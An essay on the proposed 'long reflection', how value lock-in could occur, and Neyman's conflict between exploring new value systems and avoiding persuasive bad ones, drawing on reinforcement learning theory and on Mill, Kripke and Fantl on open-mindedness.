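# Exploring new values without being captured by bad ones during long-run moral reflection

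## The proposal to reflect before deciding the long-run future

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting centuries or far longer, in which humanity would work out what is valuable before making irreversible decisions. Its best-known advocates are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. The people reflecting would need to consider many moral outlooks, including some that nobody has thought of yet, or they might settle early on a poor one. They would also need to avoid bad outlooks so persuasive that hardly anyone who examines them goes on to reject them. These two needs are in tension, which matters most when a society is about to do something permanent.

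### Why someone might doubt their own values

A value system is a set of views about what is worth pursuing for its own sake and how to weigh those things against each other. People with different value systems often want the same things as means to their different ends. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, compares two theories of what makes a life go well: pleasant experience alone, or getting what one wants. Both theories favour good health as a means, so for now their adherents can agree on a great deal. With enough power over how lives go, the first group might aim at something like undifferentiated bliss with few wants left in it, which the second group might think worse than an ordinary life.

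MacAskill doubts present-day values because even thoughtful people in the past made serious moral errors. In a 2018 interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he gave the example of Aristotle, who was intelligent, deeply committed to ethics and ahead of his time on many questions. Aristotle nonetheless believed slavery was justified, because he thought that some people could have good things in life only if others were slaves. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold beliefs that later generations will find just as appalling.

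A more recent case concerns animals and the environment. Ord recalled on the Future of Life Institute's podcast about *The Precipice* that in the 1950s people left the environment almost entirely out of ethics and scarcely saw animal welfare as an ethical question. Schools now teach both. Yet farming has become worse for animals. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that factory farms did not exist in 1900, and that people now slaughter some 200 million chickens a day. They also give a reason why such an error could last. People who suffered slavery or discrimination could protest, strike and persuade, and much past moral improvement came about because they did. Chickens can't do this, and neither could artificial minds designed never to complain.

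Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves raise an objection to this argument from history. Anyone who judges the past by modern values will find that societies improved as they adopted those values. Liberal values might have spread because China did not have the industrial revolution and Germany lost the Second World War, because they suited industrial economies, or because trading partners rewarded conformity. None of these explanations requires the values to be correct. But people today have reason to examine their values further whether or not those values are an improvement. If they are, thoughtful people in the past were badly wrong without noticing, and if they are not, people today owe their values largely to accident and convenience.

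### Lock-in, and why the order matters

Doubt of this sort would need no special response if people could always correct their mistakes later, and they usually can. Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* that humanity has done well by trial and error: when something goes wrong, people work out why, and seeing the damage makes them willing to change. But trial and error fails when a mistake removes the chance to try again.

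Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change a set of values or institutions any longer, or only with great difficulty. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in*, define it more exactly, and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls theirs the best definition he knows. A feature of society locks in at a given time if two things hold:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
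- After it, the uncertainty is much smaller, and far fewer outcomes have any real probability.

The three researchers use the term "global value lock-in" when the feature in question is the values of powerful actors. After such a lock-in, everyone with power holds values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The definition doesn't require change to be impossible, so a ruling group that could revise its values but never will has also locked them in. Lock-in is also a matter of degree, since the definition sets no threshold for how far the uncertainty has to fall.

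Nothing in human history has lasted like that, but MacAskill replies that technology may remove the limits past rulers faced. They died, and they could neither settle what the next generation would value nor build institutions that would reliably serve their aims after their deaths. The main technology he has in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. A dominant government could give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution and put it in charge of the army and the police. The government could store copies in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from the goal. Rulers might also live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo with copies of himself. Or people might design their descendants to share their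 values, or edit their own minds so that no evidence could shake a favoured belief. MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it likely enough to matter for what people do now.

Lock-in may also happen gradually, without anyone planning it. A world government that could count on only ten years in power might use them to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure the next forty. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* calls this dynamic "lock-in escape velocity". Because of it, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to hold power forever.

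This is why it matters whether a society reflects before it acts or afterwards. If it acts first, it may discover that it chose badly when it is too late to do anything about it, and if it has locked in its values, it may never recognize the mistake.

### What Ord and MacAskill propose

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord makes the long reflection the second of three stages in a grand strategy for humanity. He argues that human power has grown so much faster than human wisdom that humanity can now destroy its own future. The first stage is therefore to reach existential security, where the total risk of existential catastrophe across all future time is low. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, or a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody could escape.

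Existential security is a demanding condition, because small yearly risks add up. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through a case in which humanity could last a trillion years and faces a risk of 1 in 100 trillion each year, which makes the total risk about 1 percent. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that he estimates the risk for the present century alone at one in six.

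Reflection is the second stage, and in the third humanity acts on the result. This division is appealing partly because people alive now can leave the hardest questions for later. On Ord's account, they have to avoid the outcomes that are clearly among the worst, but they do not have to find out what goodness is. Critics object that reaching security would itself require irreversible decisions of the kind the reflection should settle.

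Proposals for how long the second stage should last vary enormously. The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry from the effective altruism movement (which seeks the most effective ways of doing good), lists several. Ord suggests centuries or more, the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill perhaps a million. These figures rest on reasoning about proportion, and nobody derived them from a model of how moral inquiry proceeds. MacAskill compares the reflection to the time a person spends thinking before committing to a career, and notes that the Earth alone has half a billion to a billion years left. In a future of a billion years, 10,000 years would be the same share as about seven hours in a life of eighty years.

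Ord and MacAskill picture the participants somewhat differently. Ord describes a public conversation that people could join if they wished, while others pursued their own projects. MacAskill describes something closer to an enormous research programme, with perhaps ten billion people debating what is of value while holding off from settling the stars or building civilisation in one particular way. He would like them to be more intelligent, better informed and more capable of empathy than people today, because these traits look good on nearly any moral view. AI systems could do moral philosophy alongside them, offering arguments and perhaps creating new moral experiences. People would still judge what is right, or would hand over that judgement only gradually. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless simply to tell a very capable AI to work out what is right and then do it, since that would close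 off options at the start.

Ord names some practical questions that the reflection should answer. How should humanity govern a growing number of planets? Should all people keep certain qualities in common, or should they be free to change in different directions over millions of years? If many civilisations go their own way, do they need a constitution to prevent war between them? MacAskill hopes the reflection will produce a shared goal that people with very different values could all support. Where they could not agree, he would accept a compromise in which one part of civilisation pursued art and flourishing as common sense understands them and another part pursued pure bliss.

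MacAskill (2025) has since loosened the proposal. *Better Futures* treats the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia", his word for a state from which society can guide itself to a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. Society also doesn't have to fix the length of the reflection in advance. *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* sketches a country that pauses its most advanced AI development for a month, uses the month to see whether it needs longer, and extends the pause if so. Similarly, a global convention might write a constitution to last one year and then renegotiate it. Reflection extended in this way might take thousands of years or end within months.

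### What it would mean to get values right

The proposal assumes that reflection can go better or worse, and philosophers disagree about what makes that so. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. If it is correct, getting values right means discovering those truths, and a whole society could be wrong about them even if all its members were content. Agreement would then be some evidence. MacAskill said in 2018 that if a correct moral view exists, he would hope for very well-informed people with vast amounts of time to converge on it, and that if they didn't, he would be more doubtful that there was a fact of the matter. People might still not act on the moral truth. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that it would strike most people as weird, even alien. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate those who hold them, people may prefer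 not to learn what would move them to act against their own interests, and if not, people may learn the truth and carry on as before.

Idealizing subjectivism holds that what is valuable for a person is what an improved version of that person would value. This version might know all the relevant facts, reason without mistakes and have as long to think as the questions require. Someone's present values are mistaken where the idealized version would reject them. The simplest kind of subjectivism leaves almost no room for such mistakes, because it holds that one outcome is better than another just when the speaker prefers it. Idealizing subjectivism lets people who doubt realism take part in most of the same discussion as realists. MacAskill suggests that antirealists can replace references to the correct moral view with references to the preferences they would have after some ideal process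 of reflection.

Subjectivists face a hard choice about how to idealize a person's values. They must decide how much weight to give first intuitions against a simple and general theory, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far the idealized self may move from the starting point. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that subjectivists have no objective procedure for making these decisions, because they became subjectivists out of suspicion of objective moral standards. They expect people who reflect in different ways to reach different conclusions. The similarity of people's values today is only weak evidence against this, since two people who walk from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. On this view, getting values right could mean something different for each person, and even if everyone came to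 share the same values, that alone would not show that the reflection had gone well.

### What the people reflecting would take in

Realists and idealizing subjectivists can agree that a person may reflect for a long time and still end up with the wrong values. How likely that is must depend partly on what the person encounters while reflecting, and the proposal gives little detail about this. Ord and MacAskill describe the security, time and knowledge that participants should have. MacAskill adds that participants should not commit to a single moral method and should keep as much open as possible, but he said in 2018 that the structure of the reflection still needed a lot of work.

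People arrive at moral views through particular books, arguments, friendships and experiences. Nobody can take in all of these, and some may do harm. *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) quotes the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who suspects that certain ingredients could be "cancerous" and distort an otherwise good reflection from the inside. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the possibility of ideas so potent that a person who merely considers one is highly likely to adopt it. Security and ample time would not protect anyone against such an idea, and keeping an open mind might lead people to it. The proposal therefore leaves open what people should read, hear and try during the reflection, and whether they should avoid anything.

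## Why listening widely conflicts with avoiding traps

*Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI* exactly states the conflict between hearing many value systems and avoiding dangerously persuasive ones. Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety theory, wrote it in January 2024 as a memo for the 2024 Summit on Existential Security and later posted it on the forum LessWrong.

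Neyman starts from a hopeful situation in which a society has built a superintelligent AI that does what people want, and could now settle the stars. He agrees that people should keep reflecting before they lock anything in, but he thinks there is a substantial chance that they would reflect badly enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Neyman's definitions

Neyman measures value systems against a perfect reflective process. This is an imagined reflection in which nothing goes wrong and humanity realises its full potential, as an outside observer would judge it. He then defines five terms, each for a particular person:

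- A value system is **good** if it is at least half as good as the one the person would end up with in the perfect reflective process.
- It is **bad** if it is at most 1% as good as that one.
- It is **viral** if merely considering it gives the person a more than 50% chance of adopting it permanently.
- It is a **trap** if it is both viral and bad.
- A person is **informed** if they have considered a good value system, whether or not they adopted it.

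Neyman uses "considering" a value system to mean entertaining it closely enough to have a large chance of adopting it if it is viral. Someone can know that a sect exists, how many people have joined it and how they dress without having considered its doctrine in this sense.

Neyman uses these terms to state two goals. Thorough exploration means that a majority of people become informed within the next billion years. Trap avoidance means that fewer than half of the people informed by then have considered a trap.

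### Why people cannot simply look and decide

Thorough exploration requires something like a duty to listen, which means considering any new value system from another person or an AI that might be substantially better than one's own. Neyman thinks that without this duty people would probably settle on their final values too early. But a newly proposed trap is also a new value system that might be substantially better, so the duty applies to it too.

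A person can usually examine a proposed value system and reject it if it is bad, but if the system is a trap, examining it is how she gets captured. Suppose a woman considers a new value system and finds it convincing. She may have had a real moral insight, or the system may have captured her, and in either case she would probably say that she now sees something she had missed. Her conviction is evidence for the system only if a trap would have been less likely than a real insight to produce it. Asking people who adopted the system earlier does not help much, because they may have been captured too.

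She could instead refuse every value system that seems viral. She might recognise these from a distance by counting how many of the people who consider a system adopt it. Neyman objects that this would rule out many of the best value systems, which will probably be viral too, at least to the extent that it is generally easier to convince people of true things than false ones. Neyman concludes that people probably have to distinguish good viral systems from bad ones without considering either.

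This last step is questionable. To be informed, a person only has to consider a system half as good as the ideal, and some systems of that quality may not be viral. People who refused everything viral could then still meet both goals, though they might never hear the best ideas. This strategy would fail if nearly all good systems were viral, and nobody knows what share are. It also would not help the first people to consider a new system, because they have no earlier listeners to count.

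The conflict also depends on whether traps exist. Neyman thinks they do, partly because he doesn't expect a value system's persuasiveness to correlate closely with how good it is.

### What the two goals allow

The goals are less demanding than they sound. In a population of 100, thorough exploration requires 51 people to become informed, and trap avoidance allows 25 of those 51 to consider a trap. That leaves 26 people who are informed and have never considered a trap. Trap avoidance doesn't limit how many of the 49 uninformed people consider traps, so as many as 74 of the 100 could consider one. On average, more than 37 of those 74 would adopt a trap permanently.

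Even the remaining 26 need not have good values. Neyman counts people as informed if they considered a good value system and turned it down, or if they considered one only after a trap had captured them and they could no longer adopt it. A society could therefore meet both goals without anyone adopting a good value system. One defense is that a reflection can offer people good ideas but shouldn't force them to accept any. The goals would then describe a fair opportunity to get values right, which is less than most advocates of the long reflection hope for.

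There is also a wide range between good and bad. A viral value system worth 20% of the ideal falls in that range, so it is not a trap. If everyone considered a good value system and later adopted this mediocre one permanently, the society would meet both goals and still lose 80% of what it could have achieved.

The threshold for virality creates a similar difficulty. If 49% of the people who consider a bad value system adopt it permanently, it does not count as viral. Yet if the chances are independent, a person who considered two such systems would have a 74% chance of permanently adopting one of them, and a person who considered five would have a 97% chance. Neyman acknowledges that ideas that are persuasive, but not enough to count as viral, could be a large source of lost value in the far future.

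"Half as good" only makes sense if value has a true zero, as length does. Temperature in Celsius has no true zero, so ten degrees isn't half as warm as twenty. If value is like Celsius temperature, Neyman's percentages have no fixed meaning. If value does have a zero, a natural choice is an outcome exactly as good as an empty universe. Any value system that leads to an empty universe or something worse is then bad, so the goals give equal weight to a trap that wastes the future and a trap that fills it with suffering.

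A value system can also be good for one person and bad for another. If moral realism is correct and the perfect process would lead everyone to the truth, the same systems are good for everybody. But on idealizing subjectivism, people might end up with different values even when nothing goes wrong, so an insight for one person could be a trap for another. People may also differ in how susceptible they are to a given idea. In either case, if a friend considered a value system and came to no harm, that would be weaker evidence that it is safe for others.

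These problems concern where Neyman sets his cutoffs, and moving the cutoffs would not remove the conflict. Most of the obvious fixes would make it worse. For example, if viral systems worth 20% of the ideal counted as traps, people would have more traps to avoid.

### How much listening is too much

The severity of the conflict depends on how common traps are compared with good value systems. A simple model, which is not Neyman's and uses invented percentages, can illustrate this. Suppose that each person considers *n* value systems, drawn independently at random from a very large pool, and that nobody can screen them beforehand. A share *g* of the pool is good and a share *t* consists of traps. People captured by a trap go on considering new systems like everyone else.

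A person's chance of being informed after *n* draws is 1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ, and their chance of having met no trap is (1 − *t*)ⁿ. If 1% of systems are good (*g* = 0.01), a majority of people are informed after 69 draws each. If 0.1% are traps (*t* = 0.001), more than half have still met no trap after 692 draws. Both goals are therefore met for any *n* from 69 to 692.

If 2% of systems are traps, more than half of the population stays unexposed to traps only up to *n* = 34, and at that point only 29% are informed. Neyman's second goal concerns only informed people, which raises the limit to 35, because at least one of an informed person's draws was a good system rather than a trap. Exploration still requires *n* to be at least 69, so no amount of listening meets both goals.

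| Share of traps | Systems each person considers | Informed | Informed people who met no trap | Everyone: informed and met no trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 69 | 50.0% | 93% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 239 | 91% | 79% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 692 | 99.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1% | 69 | 50.0% | 50.3% | 25% |
| 2% | 34 | 29% | 51% | 15% |
| 2% | 69 | 50.0% | 25% | 13% |

(Good systems make up 1% of the pool in every row. At 69 systems the informed share is just above one half.)

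As a rough rule, a society can meet both goals only if good value systems are at least as common as traps. When each makes up 1% of systems, listening to 69 systems is just enough, and it produces the weak success described above, with about a quarter of people informed and unexposed. When traps are rare, that share peaks at 72%, after 239 systems. Listening beyond that point exposes more people to traps than it informs. To stop at the best point, a society would have to know how common traps and good systems are, which nobody knows.

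The assumption that captured people go on listening is optimistic. They might instead stop considering anything new, and then the outcome would depend on whether they met a good system or a trap first. If every trap captured everyone who considered it, the chance of ever becoming informed would be *g*/(*g* + *t*), however long people kept exploring. With 1% good systems and 2% traps, that is one in three. Even if traps captured only slightly more than half of those who considered them, the chance would be just under one half, so thorough exploration would still fail. Where traps are rare, it matters little whether captured people stop listening, since the minimum number of systems to consider rises only from 69 to 73.

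Independent draws are also unrealistic, because people who adopt a value system often promote it. Viral systems may therefore reach others far more often than they would if draws were independent. If traps made up 0.1% of the pool but were ten times as likely as other systems to reach people, they would make up about 1% of the systems people considered, and the society would be close to the limit. Promotion could also help by spreading good viral systems.

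Neyman's period of a billion years makes a steady risk harder to accept. A person who considered about nine systems a year would reach 692 in a life of eighty years. Someone who lived indefinitely would eventually pass that number at any constant pace. Small recurring risks add up, as they do with extinction. Listening forever could be reasonably safe only if the chance that the next system is a trap kept falling, fast enough to keep the total risk low.

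### Agents that must try everything

A result in reinforcement learning theory supports a similar conclusion without any invented percentages. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents, usually computer programs, that choose actions, observe what happens and receive a numerical reward. Such an agent has to explore to learn which actions are rewarding. Much of the theory assumes that the environment is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other with suitable actions, and so can recover from every mistake.

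Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including ones that change over time and never restart. They ask what happens to an agent that is guaranteed to learn to do well in all of them.

Asymptotic optimality is a guarantee about the gap between the reward an agent can expect and the most that any agent could expect from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, this gap shrinks to zero with probability 1. In the weak version, only the average gap over time has to shrink to zero. Both versions compare the agent only with what is still achievable from its current position, so an agent in a trap it can't escape counts as optimal if it does as well as possible there.

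Their proof also assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. They call this assumption No Heaven. The agent may still receive the maximum reward any number of times. The same result holds even without this assumption for the agents that researchers had already shown to be asymptotically optimal.

The proof has two main steps. Suppose an agent tries some plan ten times and then never again. Now imagine a second environment that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but in which an eleventh attempt would bring maximum reward forever. The agent has seen nothing that rules this environment out. An agent that never makes the eleventh attempt would fall permanently short there, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies after any finite number of attempts, so an asymptotically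 optimal agent must try every computable plan infinitely often, as long as the circumstances for trying it keep recurring.

Some of these plans may be fatal. Suppose the agent keeps getting opportunities to carry out a plan that has a probability of at least ε of destroying it. After *N* attempts, its chance of survival is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which approaches zero as *N* grows. The chance of meeting no trap in the model above has the same expression.

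The agent escapes destruction only if those opportunities stop. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated once they have stopped. They point out that psychiatric hospitals treat a pen as something a patient could use for self-harm, so an agent with no means of destroying itself must have lost much of its normal power to act. They prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker result, in which the opportunities may continue but become too rare to count as regular.

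The theorem applies to destruction and any other event that would show up in the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards. Capture by bad values would qualify if it showed in the person's later actions.

As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might always be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle it by jumping.

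An agent can avoid this fate by giving up on some possibilities. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that maximises its expected reward given its beliefs. It can choose a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2, or a doubtful action that gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on. The agent begins by thinking it 50% likely that this moment will never come. At the start, trying the doubtful action once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent should try it. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102 in 103, and one more try is worth at most about 0.46. The agent sensibly stops trying, so it will never find out if the action would have started giving rewards at step 150.

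Something similar happens when a person stops listening. After they have considered a hundred disappointing value systems, it may be reasonable for them to expect little from the next one and keep their current values. But they might then never find a far better system.

### Learning with an adviser

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows more simply that learning alone cannot keep an agent safe. In one environment, action A gives a reward of 1 each time, and action B leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out, and any method it uses will do badly in at least one of them. Kosoy also calls the zero-reward state a trap, but "dead end" avoids confusion with Neyman's term.

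Kosoy's solution is to give the agent an adviser. At each step the agent either acts for itself or delegates the choice to the adviser, and in the second case it observes what the adviser did and what happened next. The adviser has to meet two conditions:

- It never takes an action that leads to a dead end.
- In every state, it has at least some small fixed chance of taking the action that is best in the long run.

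The agent begins with a list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It picks one at random, favouring likelier ones, and plans the best actions as if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses it still takes seriously. If any of them implies that the adviser would never take this action, the agent delegates to the adviser, because the action might be dangerous. It learns from each delegation and discards hypotheses that have become very improbable. This carries a small risk, because one of them could be true, but otherwise the agent might never act without delegating.

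Kosoy proves that such an agent can come close to the best possible performance, with a bound on its average shortfall that shrinks towards zero as the agent plans further ahead. The agent also needs help less and less often, because the number of delegations in the proof grows with the fourth root of the planning horizon. A horizon 10,000 times as long requires only about ten times as many. The adviser doesn't have to be skilled. Where every action is safe, even an adviser that acts at random meets both conditions, and the agent will learn to do much better than the adviser. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and it assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses.

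Cohen and colleagues use a similar idea in more general environments. Their agent, Mentee, leaves all its exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. The probability that it asks falls to zero over time, and it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that imposed a penalty of 30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it asked for help on about 7% of its steps.

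These guarantees are weaker than asymptotic optimality. Mentee is certain to match its mentor in the long run, but it may never find anything better. It could also destroy itself while acting on its own beliefs if it draws a wrong conclusion about a new situation.

### Where the parallel with moral reflection fails

The destruction theorem applies to agents that must eventually do as well as possible in every computable environment, and no society has to hold itself to that standard. Neyman's goals require only that most people consider a system that is half as good as the ideal, within a long but finite time. In the model with few traps, people could achieve this by considering a few hundred systems and then stopping. The theorem counts against a policy of never ruling anything out in a world where the dangers never go away.

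Considering an idea is also usually safer than trying an action. An agent finds out what a plan does by carrying it out, but people can often study a doctrine in detail without being persuaded by it, as historians of religion do. Considering a value system resembles an irreversible action only if the system is viral, so the parallel holds for only some of the value systems people would explore.

A society also has the advantage of having many people. The agent in the theorem has a single history, and if it is destroyed, nobody learns from its mistake. In a reflection, a few people could consider a new system first while others watched how it affected them. The others would still have to judge whether the change they saw was capture or moral progress.

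Reflection is harder in other respects. An agent in one of Kosoy's dead ends keeps receiving a reward of 0 whatever it believes, so it has an external measure of how things are going. A captured person has no such measure. They would judge their situation by the values they acquired in the trap, and might regard their capture as the best thing that ever happened to them.

It is also unclear who could act as the adviser. Kosoy has in mind tasks such as surgery or controlling a spacecraft, where people already know a lot about what to avoid. Nobody knows as much about the value systems that humanity might consider over a billion years, and an adviser who tried to learn by considering them would be the first to risk being captured by a bad one.

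An adviser might be safe without this knowledge. Cohen and colleagues observe that a mentor may avoid some very dangerous actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar, even if it cannot recognise the danger. A moral tradition could protect its followers in this way by keeping them to ideas that many generations have lived with. But Kosoy's adviser must also have some chance of choosing the best action in every state. If nobody has thought of the best value systems yet, a tradition that keeps to familiar ideas does not meet this condition.

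Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration to childhood. Parents try to make sure that a child might break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unknown risks to avoid. Parents can do this because they grew up in much the same world, but nobody has yet been through the reflection that Ord and MacAskill propose.

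## The duty to listen and how reflection fails without it

Under Neyman's duty to listen, people should not avoid hearing a new value system that might be much better than their own. The duty applies even though hearing as few new systems as possible may seem safest if nobody can guide moral reflection the way parents guide a child. Philosophers defended a similar duty long before anyone proposed a long reflection, though others have argued that a person may sometimes refuse to listen.

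### Mill's case against silencing opinions

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that nobody may silence an opinion because they are sure it is false:

1. The opinion may be true.
2. People who want to silence it deny this, but they can be wrong, and every past age held many opinions that later ages found absurd.
3. If they refuse the opinion a hearing because they feel certain, they treat their own certainty as a guarantee of truth.
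4. They therefore assume that they are infallible, and nobody is.

Mill noticed that people readily admit they are fallible but rarely take precautions against being wrong. They trust the views of the people around them instead, although the same causes that make a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Beijing.

Mill thinks human judgment deserves trust only because people can correct their mistakes. This takes discussion as well as experience, since the meaning of facts is rarely clear without interpretation. One objection is that governments have to act on fallible judgment all the time, as when they levy taxes and fight wars, so they should also be free to ban a doctrine they sincerely think dangerous. Mill replies that people may act on a belief because it has survived every attempt to refute it, and that a government that forbids such attempts removes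 the only good reason to rely on the belief.

Mill meant the argument to cover values. He tested it on belief in God and common morality, where he expected the case for silencing dissent to look strongest. He thought that people who would suppress a doctrine because it is harmful, rather than false, would also need infallible judgment, since people can dispute a doctrine's harmfulness as well as its truth. This challenges anyone who hopes to keep others away from traps. Mill's example is Marcus Aurelius, a gentle and learned emperor who persecuted Christianity because he feared it would break Roman society apart. Mill considered this one of the most tragic facts in history.

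Refusing to listen is different from silencing someone, because a woman who declines to read a book leaves others free to read it. Mill faults people for deciding a question for others, not for feeling sure of the answer. But he separately argues that people can justifiably rely on their own judgment only if they have looked for objections and heard them from people of every sort of opinion. He points out that even the Catholic Church hears a devil's advocate before it declares anyone a saint.

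That argument works well for ideas that leave people able to change their minds again, but not for traps. Mill wanted people to keep the means of correcting their judgment constantly at hand, and people who consider a trap are likely to lose those means.

His account of how truth prevails also assumes there will be further chances. He denied that truth always defeats persecution, and wrote that the authorities had put down a Reformation at least twenty times before Luther. In his view, truth has the advantage that people keep rediscovering it until one rediscovery comes at a favourable time. After a lock-in, such a time might never come.

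### Errors that people cannot see

Another argument for listening is that someone who stops keeps her existing mistakes for as long as she refuses to listen. She can't avoid this by correcting them first, because a mistaken conviction usually feels the same as a correct one. More time to think may not help either if she spends it going over arguments she already accepts.

Contrary evidence won't necessarily change the mind of someone who doesn't listen. The philosopher Heather Battaly, in *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?* (2018), defines closed-mindedness as an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. One of her examples is Samuel Cartwright, a white American doctor in the nineteenth century who believed that enslaved people lacked agency. Their escape attempts were evidence against this, but Cartwright classified the attempts as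 symptoms of a mental disorder that he had made up and attributed only to slaves. A closed-minded person can thus add to their errors while believing they are investigating.

Battaly's definition also covers people who would gladly listen but can't. In George Orwell's *1984*, the Ministry of Truth destroys facts that conflict with the party line, and Battaly thinks this plausibly makes the citizens more closed-minded, whatever they want. A long reflection could fail in a similar way if its participants wanted to hear everything but never came across the ideas they most needed.

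None of this shows that people who keep listening lose more errors than they gain. Carter and Gordon, in *Openmindedness and Truth*, argue that even virtuous open-mindedness has no interesting essential connection to truth. If most new value systems are worse than a person's own, she will benefit from hearing them only if she can tell good ones from bad ones more reliably than chance. Mill thought people must be able to do this on the whole, since otherwise human affairs would be in an almost desperate state. This inference is reasonable for medicine or engineering, where bad beliefs have visible consequences, but it is less secure for values, because people assess the results of moral discussion using the values that the discussion gave them.

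The argument also requires that a person's values can be mistaken, which moral realists and idealizing subjectivists both accept. If the simplest kind of subjectivism were true, she would mostly need to hear facts about how to get what she already wants.

### Refusing to listen to what one knows is false

Suppose a woman knows that slavery is wrong. Should she let a new value system try to persuade her that it is sometimes right? The philosopher Saul Kripke presented a puzzle in a 1972 lecture, which he published only in 2011, that seems to imply she should not. The essay *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes his argument, which applies to anything a person knows. In her case it would go roughly as follows:

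1. She knows that slavery is wrong.
2. If slavery is wrong, then any evidence that it isn't wrong is misleading, in the sense that it leads to a false conclusion.
3. She can work this out, so she knows that any such evidence is misleading.
4. If she accepted the evidence, she would lose a true belief or gain a false one, and she wants above all else to avoid that.
5. Anyone who knows that a type of action leads to something they want above all else to avoid should resolve now not to take it.
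6. So she should resolve now not to let any evidence against her belief influence her.

Kripke did not think it was rational to take this attitude towards everything a person knows, though he later added that it is sometimes rational. The standard reply comes from Gilbert Harman. As *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* explains, Harman held that new evidence can destroy knowledge. A man may know that he left a book on his desk, but if he later gets strong enough evidence that he didn't, he no longer knows it. He then doesn't know that the evidence is misleading, so he has no excuse for ignoring it.

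Kripke answered that he was talking about a resolution made in advance. When the woman makes her resolution, she still has the knowledge that justifies it, and she will keep that knowledge if she then avoids all contrary evidence. People choosing which value systems to consider also have to decide in advance, before they know what those systems would do to them.

A better reply, at least for moral reflection, is that she probably wants other things besides keeping this one belief. Kripke's argument concerns a single claim, while a value system contains many. Aristotle's ethics includes a defence of slavery along with much that people still find wise. If she refused to read him, she would protect her belief about slavery, which was in little danger, and miss the rest of what he wrote.

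People with false moral beliefs can also use this argument to dismiss objections. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* defends dogmatism about what a person knows, at least for someone who cares above all about keeping true beliefs and avoiding false ones. But it distinguishes two senses of "should". In one sense, a gravely ill woman should drink the cup in front of her if it contains a cure, even if she has no idea that it does. In the same sense, a person who knows that slavery is wrong should perhaps ignore evidence to the contrary, whether or not she realises that she knows it. A slaveholder convinced that slavery is permissible could go through the same six steps and feel just as entitled to ignore the abolitionists. His mistake would be at the first step, but he couldn't tell this from the argument.

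Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, summarises a book in which he accepts the dogmatic conclusion and extends it to controversial beliefs. For him, being open-minded towards an argument means being willing to lose confidence if, after some time, every step still seems compelling and no flaw has turned up. He makes three claims about why people sometimes shouldn't be willing:

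- A person can know that a conclusion is false without finding the flaw in an argument for it. Most people can't fault Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves, yet they know that things move.
- A person who knows a fact should do whatever that fact is a decisive reason to do. If she knows that a glass contains petrol, she should normally not drink from it.
- If an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion.

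It follows that people should disregard an argument they know to be misleading, even if they can't say what is wrong with it. Fantl applies this to beliefs about vaccines, global warming and the existence of God. He also applies it to values, since people don't have to be moral philosophers to know that certain acts are horribly wrong.

Fantl even thinks that a lack of expertise can protect people. An amateur who can't fault an argument may reason that it would look convincing to her even if it were wrong, because she doesn't really understand the subject. An expert who can't fault it has more reason to worry that the argument is right. An amateur's reasoning could be a valuable defence for ordinary people against philosophers or AI systems that could out-argue them on any topic.

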